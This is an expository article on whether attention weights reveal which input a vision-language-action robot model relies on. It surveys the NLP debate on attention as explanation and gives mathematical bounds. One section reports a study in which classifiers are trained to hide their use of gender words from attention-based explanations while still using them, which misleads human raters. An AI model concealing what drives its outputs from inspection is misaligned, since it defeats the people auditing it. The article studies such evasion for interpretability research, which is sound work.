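# Do attention weights show which input a vision-language-action model relies on?

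## Vision-language-action models and the attention inside them

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that controls a robot, using camera images and a written instruction to produce the robot's next movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the internet, and train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. The result is a transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots. Transformers compute attention weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one part of the input sequence draws on another. Researchers can record these weights while the robot works, and they often treat them as a sign of whether the model relies on the images or the instruction.

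One task in *TGRPO* (2025), a paper on training VLA models, is to pick up the butter and place it in the basket. A researcher who records the attention weights while a model computes a movement for this task might find that the action tokens, the positions in the sequence from which the model predicts the movement, give most of their attention to the image and very little to the instruction. The model may be ignoring the instruction and reaching for the butter because butter was always the right thing to grasp in this scene during training. But a small amount of attention to the word "butter" might be enough, or information from the word might have reached the action tokens through the image positions. The recorded weights are consistent with all three explanations.

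If the arm picks up the milk instead, an engineer needs to know whether the model misidentified the milk as butter or didn't use the word "butter" at all. More varied images might fix the first fault but not the second, which calls for training on the same scenes with several different instructions, or for changing the network. The instruction is also the user's main way to direct the robot. If a model does well in familiar scenes without using the words, its performance there won't reveal that it will act the same way when somebody asks for something else.

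### From camera image to motor command

OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, has one of the simpler designs. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the model receives a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and two pretrained image encoders divide it into patches and compute a vector for each patch. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) gives the number of patches as 256. The model joins the two encoders' vectors for each patch end to end, and a small network called the projector maps the result into the space in which the language model represents words. A tokeniser splits the instruction into words and fragments of words. These form a single sequence with the patches, and the language model handles both in the same way. Each item in the sequence is called a token, and its place is called its position.

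A Llama 2 language model processes the whole sequence and predicts seven action tokens, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for opening or closing it. A language model can only output tokens from its vocabulary, so the developers divided the range of each quantity into 256 equal bins and replaced the 256 least used vocabulary entries with these bins. The ranges leave out the most extreme one per cent of the training data at either end. Each predicted token is converted back into a number, and the robot's controller carries out the small movement that the seven numbers describe. The camera then supplies a new picture and the cycle repeats, about six times a second on one consumer graphics card.

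OpenVLA keeps no memory between cycles. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), which reproduces the architecture from the official code, reports a history length of one, meaning the model receives a single image and the instruction at each step. When an OpenVLA action token attends to "earlier actions", it is attending to earlier numbers in the same command, not to the arm's previous movements.

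### What an attention head computes

Inside the language model, each position has a vector called its residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Within a layer, several attention heads work in parallel to bring in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately.

Within a head, the model multiplies the residual stream of each position by three learned matrices, which yields a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. Following Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with slightly simpler notation, the head adds this to position $i$:

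$$
\text{head}(i)=\sum_{j\in R(i)} a_{ij}\,v_j W_O,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m\in R(i)}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}
$$

Here $R(i)$ is the set of positions that position $i$ may read, $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is another learned matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream. The attention weight $a_{ij}$, with which position $i$ reads position $j$, grows with the match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$. The weights are never negative and sum to one over $R(i)$. Each weight only scales the value vector that position $j$ passes on.

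The attention share of the image is the sum of the weights that the action tokens give to all image positions, and the shares of the other modalities, or kinds of input, are calculated the same way. Each share summarizes many weights. For π0.5, another VLA model, *Knowing When to Stop* (Xu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) plots a matrix of 50 action tokens against 1,018 readable positions for each of 18 layers, which makes 916,200 weights for a single pass even after averaging over heads. Of the 1,018 positions, 768 belong to images and 200 to language, so an action token that spread its attention evenly would already give the images 75 per cent.

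Attention is still worth examining because, as *Sightline* (2026) points out, it is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information from one position to another. Whatever an action token holds about the butter, whether from the picture or from the word, must have arrived through attention weights. But it need not have come directly from the position where it entered the model. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) notes that the residual stream gathers information from other tokens through earlier attention layers, so in a deeper layer, a position that began as an image patch may contain information that began as a word.

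### Which positions can read which

The attention mask, the rule that fixes $R(i)$, limits how far such mixing can go. The three models discussed most often in this literature have different masks.

| Model | Image positions read | Instruction positions read | Action tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | themselves and earlier image positions | the whole image, themselves and earlier text | the whole image, the whole instruction, themselves and earlier action tokens |
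| OpenVLA-OFT | every position | every position | every position |
| π0.5 | all images, the instruction and the robot state | all images, the instruction and the robot state | all of these, and every action token |

OpenVLA's input sequence starts with the image, followed by a fixed question that contains the instruction, and then the action tokens. Its mask is causal, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Because the text follows the image, no word can influence an image position in any layer, while the instruction positions can attend to the whole image and pass information from it to later positions. OpenVLA is also autoregressive, which means it predicts one action token, appends it to the sequence and then predicts the next. The first of the seven action numbers is therefore predicted at the last position of the prompt, so an analysis should group that position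 with the action tokens even though it is part of the text.

OpenVLA-OFT is a version of the same model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned to act faster. The sequence ends in a row of empty action embeddings, identical except for their position codes, and the model fills them all in a single pass (parallel decoding) instead of predicting its numbers one after another. Kim and colleagues also replaced the causal mask with a bidirectional one, so image positions can attend to the instruction. For the simulated tasks described below, the model predicts an action chunk of eight consecutive movements with seven numbers each, which makes 56 action tokens. A small network converts their final vectors directly into continuous values, without bins. The sequence can also include the 256 patches of a wrist camera and one position for the robot's joint angles and gripper state.

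π0.5, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, developed at the company Physical Intelligence, divides the work between two transformers of 18 layers each. The larger one is a vision-language model. It processes the images, the instruction and the robot's state (written out as text tokens), and all of these read one another in both directions. The smaller one, the action expert, starts from 50 future actions filled with random noise and refines them in ten steps by flow matching, a technique in which a network learns the direction that leads from noise to a plausible action. At each layer its action tokens read the images, the text and one another. No image or text position ever reads an action token. *RoboMME* (2026), which builds policies on the same backbone, calls this scheme blockwise causal attention: free reading within a block, and only backward reading from one block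 to another.

Because no information flows back from the action expert, the model can process images and text once, in a stage called the prefill, and reuse the result in all ten refinement steps. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also uses "prefill" for OpenVLA's processing of the image and prompt before action generation begins.

In work on π0.5, "the instruction" can refer to different texts. In the household robots of Black and colleagues, the model first writes a short subtask, such as picking up a plate, and conditions its movements on this text instead of the user's original request. In the set-up that Shi and colleagues analyse, the sequence contains the task instruction itself.

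The same attention share can thus mean different things. If 80 per cent of an OpenVLA action token's attention goes to the image, it goes to positions that contain no information from the instruction. In OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, the image positions may already contain information from the word "butter", and the same figure doesn't show whether they do. Attention among action tokens also varies in meaning, because OpenVLA's action tokens hold numbers already chosen, π0.5's hold partly refined guesses, and OpenVLA-OFT's start out empty.

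### What it means to rely on a modality

The claim that a model "relies mostly on the image" may be about any of three things: where the action tokens direct their attention, what information the positions they attend to carry, or how the action would change if an input changed. Attention weights measure the first by definition. The second requires examining the vectors themselves, for instance by training a small classifier to recover the target object's name from the image positions alone. The third requires changing the input, or blocking its path, and comparing the results.

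A model can rely on an input much more or much less than its attention weights suggest. It might give the word "butter" two per cent of its attention and still reach for the milk when the word changes to "milk". Another model might give the instruction a third of its attention and produce the same movement whatever the instruction says, because the value vectors at those tokens barely differ between instructions. A model may also encode information without using it. Shi and colleagues criticise earlier studies of VLA models' internal representations for establishing what a model encodes but not whether that information plays a causal part in producing the action.

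Reliance, in what follows, always has the last of these senses: how much the action changes when the information in one modality is changed or removed. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AVA-VLA*, write the whole computation of a VLA model as a function from image tokens and language tokens to an action. With $f$ for such a function, $I$ for the image and $\ell$ for the instruction, reliance on language is

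$$
\text{Rel}_{\text{language}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,d\big(f(I,\ell),\,f(I,\ell')\big)\right]
$$

where $\ell'$ is the altered or empty instruction, $d$ measures the distance between two actions, and the average runs over the situations of interest. Exchanging the image instead of the instruction gives reliance on vision. Ferrando and colleagues describe the counterpart for language models, in which researchers delete a token and take the resulting change in the predicted word's probability as a measure of its importance. For π0.5 the comparison also has to hold the starting noise fixed, or average over many draws of it, since two runs on identical inputs may otherwise differ.

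Reliance, as defined here, is a difference between two runs of the model. Attention weights describe only one run, so they don't show reliance unless some further argument connects that run to the other.

How much a model relies on an input depends on what replaces that input. Changing "butter" to "milk" should change the movement a lot, while a paraphrase should hardly change it. Reliance also depends on the moment. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot that must scoop a named ingredient into a bowl, where the words may matter only once the robot holds the spoon and has to choose an ingredient. An average over the whole episode would almost completely hide that effect. Many experiments measure the success rate, the percentage of episodes in which the robot completes the task, instead of the distance between actions. The success rate is coarser because it can miss a change in movement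 when the robot still puts the butter in the basket.

### LIBERO and its perturbed versions

Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks, and provided 50 human demonstrations for each of its 130 tasks. Four suites of ten tasks each are relevant here. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must pick the right one of two identical bowls by its location. In LIBERO-Object, which includes the butter task, the target object changes from task to task. In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and their arrangement stay the same and only the goal changes, so the robot cannot tell from the first image what it should do. LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks.

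Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test repeats the instructions, objects, surroundings and goals of the training tasks and shifts only the starting positions slightly. A model could therefore pass by replaying a memorised movement for each scene. To address this, LIBERO-PRO varies the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies seven kinds of change: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, lighting, background textures and image noise.

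The language perturbation in LIBERO-Plus rewrites the instruction in richer and more complex terms but leaves the task unchanged, so a model can score well whether it understands the instruction or never uses it. The task perturbation in LIBERO-PRO changes the target object or the required action, so a model that replays its old movement fails.

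## The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers in natural language processing began arguing in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Their models were mostly small text classifiers. A recurrent network, typically a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), processed the text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a label such as "positive review". Each word had exactly one weight, so people could easily highlight the heavily weighted words and take them as the reason for the label.

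### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, heavily weighted words should also matter by other measures of importance, and moving the attention to different words should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

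They compared how attention ranked the words with the rankings from two other measures. The gradient is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out is how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention had a mean τ of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey or baseball, the values were between 0.05 and 0.14. In most cases, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

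The result depended heavily on the encoder. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, the correlation (τ) between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected that the BiLSTM had lowered the correlation because any word in the text can influence each of its vectors, while a heat map assigns each vector's whole weight to the word at that position.

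To test the second expectation, they first shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The output often hardly changed, even when one word had held most of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping a classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts, they found weights that were almost as different as possible. In one negative film review, the original attention fell on "waste" and the alternative on "was", but the classifier gave the same probability that the review was negative.

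The exceptions included positive predictions of diabetes from hospital records, where a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis. Those predictions did change with the attention weights. Jain and Wallace also conceded that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that several parts of a text can each be enough to justify the same label.

Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their effect on the output, without considering the original words. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one, much as later researchers do in attention knockouts on VLA models. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

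Removing the item with the highest weight usually moved the output more than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two effects were nearly equal. This gives some support for reading the weights as an explanation, but in the vast majority of cases the predicted class stayed the same. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the class changed. Ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention far more often than the reverse, and at least 1.6 times as often in every model with an encoder. In some models, the class didn't change until most of a text of hundreds of words was gone.

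They too varied the encoder. Decisions flipped sooner when each vector drew only on a word's close neighbours, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. Two separate sets of experiments thus suggest that attention weights become harder to interpret when earlier parts of the network have mixed the inputs.

### "An explanation; not the explanation"

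Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights for each text separately, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result.

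"Attention is not not Explanation" also objects that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

They proposed four tests. The simplest was to train the model with equal weights on all words. This lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it," they concluded, and dropped both datasets. The hockey and baseball result bears on Jain and Wallace's study, because some of the study's weakest correlations came from that task. On the diabetes records, equal weights lowered F1 more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

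Another test measured how much attention varies between models trained identically from eight random starting points. Attention varied little on short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), but it varied so much on the negative diabetes cases that the alternative weights looked much less unusual.

For the last two tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained entire "adversary" models to copy the original's predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. They also took attention weights from trained models and fixed them in a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores.

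| Weights in the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| taken from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original model's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were mostly much worse, and on both film-review datasets they were worse than no guidance. The exception was the anaemia dataset, where most cases are positive and a few words usually determine the label. So trained attention does contain information about which words are useful. But on IMDb, one adversary matched the original model's F1 score with clearly different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that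 this should worry anyone who looks to attention for the one true explanation of how a model reached its output.

### Training a model to hide its attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, went after a practical use of attention, checking whether a model uses information that it shouldn't. One of their classifiers had to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies. They had thinned out the female surgeons and male physicians so that gender would help. Then they added a penalty to the training objective,

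$$
\mathcal{R}=-\lambda\,\log\Big(1-\sum_{j\in\mathcal{I}}a_j\Big),
$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of gender words, $a_j$ the attention weight on word $j$, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the gender words take up more of the attention.

Penalising the BiLSTM model's attention to gender words cut their share of attention from 50.3 per cent to 0.08 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. A model trained without the gender words reached only 93.3 per cent, so the penalised model was evidently still using them. Three graduate students who saw the highlighted biographies attributed 66 per cent of the original model's predictions to gender, but none of the penalised model's. They rated the penalised model's highlighting almost as trustworthy as the original's (2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4).

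The models had more than one way of using words that received little attention. On a task of identifying gender from pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training. The BiLSTM model still got more than 99 per cent right, because its recurrent connections had already carried the information to neighbouring words. A model without such connections dropped to about 50 per cent. During training it had learned longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for tiny attention weights but could not make up for weights of zero.

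They also tested BERT, a 12-layer transformer, using a mask to block attention between the gender words and the other words. The position that produces the label could therefore get the gender information only by attending directly to the gender words. The measured attention to those words still fell below a thousandth of one per cent, with accuracy unchanged at 97.2 per cent. In a sentiment task, however, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 61 per cent when the penalty applied to the review itself.

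### Faithful and plausible explanations

Part of the disagreement was about words. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities that earlier papers had often treated as one. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The students in the biography study received plausible explanations that were not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggested that this may be the worst combination, for instance when a judge relies on a prediction of whether someone will reoffend and the explanation that comes with it.

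They conclude that people's opinions can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. This warning applies to robot heat maps too. Attention on the butter looks right because a person would look there, but that doesn't show that the model relies on it. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied whether attention explanations increase people's trust in a model. They used only tasks where attention agrees well with other importance measures, and still concluded from extensive experiments with people that it doesn't work for this purpose.

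Jacovi and Goldberg also identified the assumptions behind the usual tests of faithfulness:

- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. If so, an explanation method fails when it gives different explanations for them, which is how Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries count against attention.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly. Jain and Wallace relied on this when they compared alternative weights for one text.
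- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Tests that erase the most important words depend on this.

All of these are open to doubt. In a familiar scene, a robot policy that follows the instruction can make the same movement as one that has memorised the scene. A VLA model's inputs also do not contribute independently, because the word "butter" is useful only with a picture that shows where the butter is.

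Because any explanation simplifies the model, Jacovi and Goldberg expected researchers to find counterexamples to every method. They asked researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. On that view, attention might be a good enough guide for one VLA model on one group of tasks and useless for another.

### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should use attention to explain predictions. Most papers in the debate were about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and were implicitly written for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods are designed to provide that answer. Some multiply the gradient by the input, some trace the output back through the layers, and some erase a word and measure how the output changes. These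 methods usually cover the whole path from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one point along it, where each vector may already mix information from several words. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency also has weaknesses. Erasing a word may produce an input unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because the word was important. A list of scores, one per word, also explains little about how the words interact. They still consider it worthwhile to study what attention does inside a model, as long as nobody treats attention as a measure of importance.

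Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the relation exactly for a small model with one attention layer and a linear output. With a single head, the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the vector $e_t$ that represents word $t$ is

$$
\nabla_{e_t}f=a_t\left[W_v^{\top}w+\frac{w\cdot(v_t-\bar v)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,W_k^{\top}q\right],\qquad \bar v=\sum_s a_s v_s .
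$$

Here $a_t$ is the attention weight, $q$ the query, $v_t$ the value vector and $w$ the weights of the output layer. $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the word's value vector. The second is the effect of changing its attention weight, which matters only if its value vector differs from the average $\bar v$ in a way that changes the output layer's result.

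The attention weight multiplies everything in the brackets, which helps explain why Jain and Wallace found good agreement between attention and gradients in their simplest models. But the bracketed terms, which attention leaves out, can turn a positive weight into evidence against the predicted label. For example, attention to the milk could be what keeps the arm away from it.

Lopardo and colleagues derived a similar formula for LIME, a method that deletes random groups of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. In long texts with no repeated words, the score of word $t$ is approximately

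$$
\beta_t\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\,w\cdot\left(a_t v_t-a_t^{0}v_t^{0}\right),
$$

where the superscript 0 marks the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. If the output layer ignores $v_t$, the word's own attention weight adds nothing to the score, however large it is. The score also depends on the placeholder, so deletion always measures a word's importance relative to some substitute. Their theorems cover one layer only, and they warn that the link between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper models.

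*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) says that using attention weights directly as explanations is still debated, and points to methods that combine the weights with gradients instead of reading them raw. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of the evidence comes from text classifiers, and extends the testing to language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. It redistributes 16 to 24 per cent of the attention and checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that vision-language models often attend to the right region of an image but still reason wrongly about it.

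### Which arguments carry over to VLA models

Of the arguments in this debate, the one from mixing applies best to VLA models. Where the attention mask allows it, their earlier layers mix information across tokens, as the BiLSTM did in the classifiers. The resulting error can also be larger. A heat map of a film review might highlight the wrong word, but in OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, though not in OpenVLA, an attention share may point to the wrong modality.

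The argument from alternative weights is much weaker for vision-language-action models. Jain and Wallace could change the attention weights without changing the vectors being weighted, because only the output layer came after attention. In a transformer with many layers, changing the weights in one layer changes the vectors from which the next layer computes its own weights. Their experiment also moved attention between single words, and a shift from "waste" to "was" would not change the total share of attention on language. To undermine a claim about modalities, researchers would have to move attention between the words and the image and still get the same action, and none of the 2019 experiments tested this.

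The results with equal weights also don't carry over directly to transformers. The classifiers could do without learned attention because their recurrent networks had already passed information between positions, which a transformer can do only through attention. Bastings and Filippova cite a finding by Vashishth and colleagues (2019) that equal weights badly damage a translation model, while random weights barely affect text classification. A VLA model is more like the translation model because it has to match words with a picture. A transformer may still not need learned attention in every layer. Lopardo and colleagues describe work by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which a transformer could stay accurate with almost random attention in one layer. An attention map from one chosen layer of a VLA model is therefore weak evidence of which input the model relies on, even if the model needs attention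 as a whole.

The deception experiment refutes a rule that people also apply to ordinary models, that an input with almost no attention has almost no influence on the output. The hidden gender words still reached the output through neighbouring positions or through longer vectors. A robot developer has no reason to penalise attention to the instruction, but a VLA model could come to use either route without anybody intending it. Measurements are needed to show how often this happens.

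Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply fairly defends attention as a partial view of how a model works, but it helps less here than it did in the original debate. The engineer whose robot picked up the milk is asking the narrower question of whether the model relied on the word "butter". For a given scene and a given replacement for that word, this question has one answer, and a second acceptable explanation can't replace it.

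Erasure fits this question better, but the method needs adjusting. Serrano and Smith warned that a change of decision is too coarse a measure when a model has a huge number of possible outputs. For a robot, we can instead measure the distance between its actions with and without the erasure. Zeroing the attention weights in one layer also still lets the same information pass through other layers, and deleting one image patch may change nothing if the next patch shows the rest of the same object.

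### Earlier tests on driving, games and navigation

Researchers in machine control encountered this problem before language researchers did. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to predict steering from a front camera. The network divided each picture into a grid of 200 locations and gave each one an attention weight. To test which attended regions mattered, Kim and Canny grouped the attention into clusters, blacked out one cluster at a time in the input picture and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. On two sets of recorded drives, 62 and 58 per cent of the clusters were spurious, meaning that blacking them out did not make the prediction worse.

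Kim and Canny had a sensible explanation for this. An attention layer has to pass along every region that might matter, such as bushes in places where road signs often stand, and later layers determine which ones do. They regarded attention maps as suitable explanations once the spurious clusters were removed. But the filter may also remove regions the model relies on. If the left and right lane markings give the same information, blacking out either one alone changes the output little, so both could look irrelevant.

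In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that learn to play video games by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. The claims came from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with additional or more direct experimental support, and none of the nine based on attention maps did.

Atrey and colleagues then ran their own tests on Atari games, using saliency maps based on gradients, blurring and masked objects. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the map highlighted the area around a gap in the bricks, which fits a popular account that agents learn to aim for such tunnels. When they moved the whole wall sideways, the highlighting did not consistently follow the gap. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was highly salient. Different changes to the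 score lowered the agent's rewards by different amounts, but the saliency stayed almost the same.

These results count against saliency methods as well as attention, so Bastings and Filippova's advice can't be enough for robots. A saliency map measures how a model responds to altered pixels, but a claim that an agent aims at tunnels is about objects and their arrangement. Atrey and colleagues tested that claim by changing the game. LIBERO-PRO similarly tests VLA models by moving the objects or changing the task.

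One navigation model uses attention weights directly to choose where to go. Recurrent VLN-BERT, introduced by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2020) in *VLN BERT*, follows written directions through a building. At each step it receives the instruction, a token that summarises the journey so far, and the views in the directions it could take. It takes the attention scores from the summary token to these views in the last of its 12 layers, averages them over the heads, and turns them into weights, which it uses as the probabilities of going each way.

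These weights directly influence the action, since a weight of 0.9 on a doorway gives the agent a 90 per cent probability of choosing it. But they don't show how much the agent relied on the words, because earlier layers have already mixed information from the instruction into the representations of the views. The weight could be 0.9 whether the agent was following the directions or had merely learned to prefer doorways.

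## What an attention weight implies mathematically

An attention weight only scales a value vector, so a word's direct contribution also depends on the length of its vector. A word with a weight of 0.02 contributes only a fiftieth of its vector, so a small attention share limits what a modality can contribute directly, provided its vectors aren't too long. A large share implies much less, because even a word with a weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing if its vector is short.

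### What a small share rules out

Consider one action token $i$ in one head of one layer. Let $u_j=v_jW_O$ be the transformed value vector of position $j$, which is the value vector after the head's output matrix has mapped it into the residual stream. The positions of a modality $R$ together contribute the vector $c_R=\sum_{j\in R}a_{ij}u_j$. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so

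$$
\|c_R\|\;\le\;\sum_{j\in R}a_{ij}\|u_j\|\;\le\;s_R\,\max_{j\in R}\|u_j\|,\qquad s_R=\sum_{j\in R}a_{ij},
$$

where $s_R$ is the modality's attention share. If the instruction has a share of 2 per cent and its longest transformed value vector has length 5, the instruction positions add a vector no longer than 0.1.

The bound applies to the direct route, in which action tokens read a modality's own positions. Calculating it requires the vector lengths as well as the attention share. For example, Pruthi and colleagues' classifier learned long vectors for pronouns, which kept the product of weight and length large while the weights shrank.

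Reliance concerns a change in the input, which requires one more condition. Let $m_L$ be the attention-weighted average of the transformed value vectors at the language positions, and $m_0$ the same average over all other positions. With a language share of $s$, the head's output is $s\,m_L+(1-s)\,m_0$. Now replace "butter" with "milk". In the first layer, neither the action token's query nor the image positions contain anything from the instruction, so only the language positions change. The softmax preserves the ratios among all the other weights, which leaves $m_0$ as it was. With primes for the new instruction, the output changes by

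$$
\Delta=s'(m_L'-m_0)-s(m_L-m_0),\qquad \|\Delta\|\le 2M(s+s'),
$$

where $M$ is the length of the longest transformed value vector at any position under either instruction. The share therefore has to be small for both instructions. An analyst who measures it only for "butter" hasn't ruled out that "milk" would attract far more attention.

Small contributions can also add up. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a π0.5 model with eight heads in each layer of its action expert. Over 18 layers and ten refinement steps, the instruction can contribute a little through each of 1,440 head outputs.

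### Why a large share guarantees nothing

Attention weights give no matching lower bound on a modality's contribution. A modality can receive all of a head's attention and still contribute a zero vector if its value vectors are zero or cancel out. For example, the value vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each weighted 0.5, sum to zero. Even a large contribution doesn't show that the model relies on the instruction if it is the same whether the instruction contains "butter" or "milk".

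*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) proves more generally that when the number of positions a head can read, $n$, exceeds its dimension, $d_h$, different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. The output is a weighted sum of $n$ vectors in a space of only $d_h$ dimensions, so some of the vectors are combinations of others. Even if the weights have to stay non-negative and sum to one, they can vary in at least $n-d_h-1$ independent directions without changing the output. The heads of OpenVLA's language model have 128 dimensions, so its 256 image patches alone leave at least 127 such directions.

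In general, some of these alternative weights also have a different image share. The exception is a head whose value vectors have, along some direction, one fixed component at every language position and a different one at every image position, because the output then determines the share. The theorem doesn't show how much the share can change, and a weight that is already near zero can't fall much further. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to Jain and Wallace, that a trained model computes only one of the possible sets of weights for a given input, also applies here. Still, two heads with different image shares can make exactly the same contribution.

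Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removed a peak of attention on the marker that separates two passages. The correlation between effective and recorded attention fell as sequences got longer, so the two may differ more in VLA models with hundreds of image positions. Effective attention can include negative weights, so its weights can't be read as shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects to this and proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

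Keeping heavily weighted positions can even lower a model's success rate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Magnitude*, kept only 45 of the 256 image tokens in CogACT, another VLA model. On a task with drawers, leaving out the most attended tokens gave a success rate of 77.3 per cent, 4.6 points higher than keeping all 256. On a task of moving one object near another, keeping the most attended tokens worked better, with 80.0 against 73.8 per cent. Their ranking sums the attention from all positions, not just from action tokens, but the results show that it is unsafe to equate weight with usefulness.

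### Weighting attention by vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, suggested measuring the length of what a position actually adds, $\|a_{ij}u_j\|$, instead of the weight alone. Summed over a modality and divided by the total, this gives the norm-weighted share:

$$
\tilde s_R=\frac{\sum_{j\in R}a_{ij}\,\|v_jW_O\|}{\sum_{m\in R(i)}a_{im}\,\|v_mW_O\|}.
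$$

Here $R(i)$ is again the set of all positions that the action token may read.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the norm-based measure on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that separator markers, full stops and commas receive unusually large weights. These positions contribute little under the norm-based measure, because large weights tend to coincide with short vectors. For the separator marker, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. More frequent words also had shorter vectors. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length, but only 0.06 with weight. In a German-to-English translation system, Kobayashi and colleagues matched source words to their translations more accurately with the norm-based measure than with the weights.

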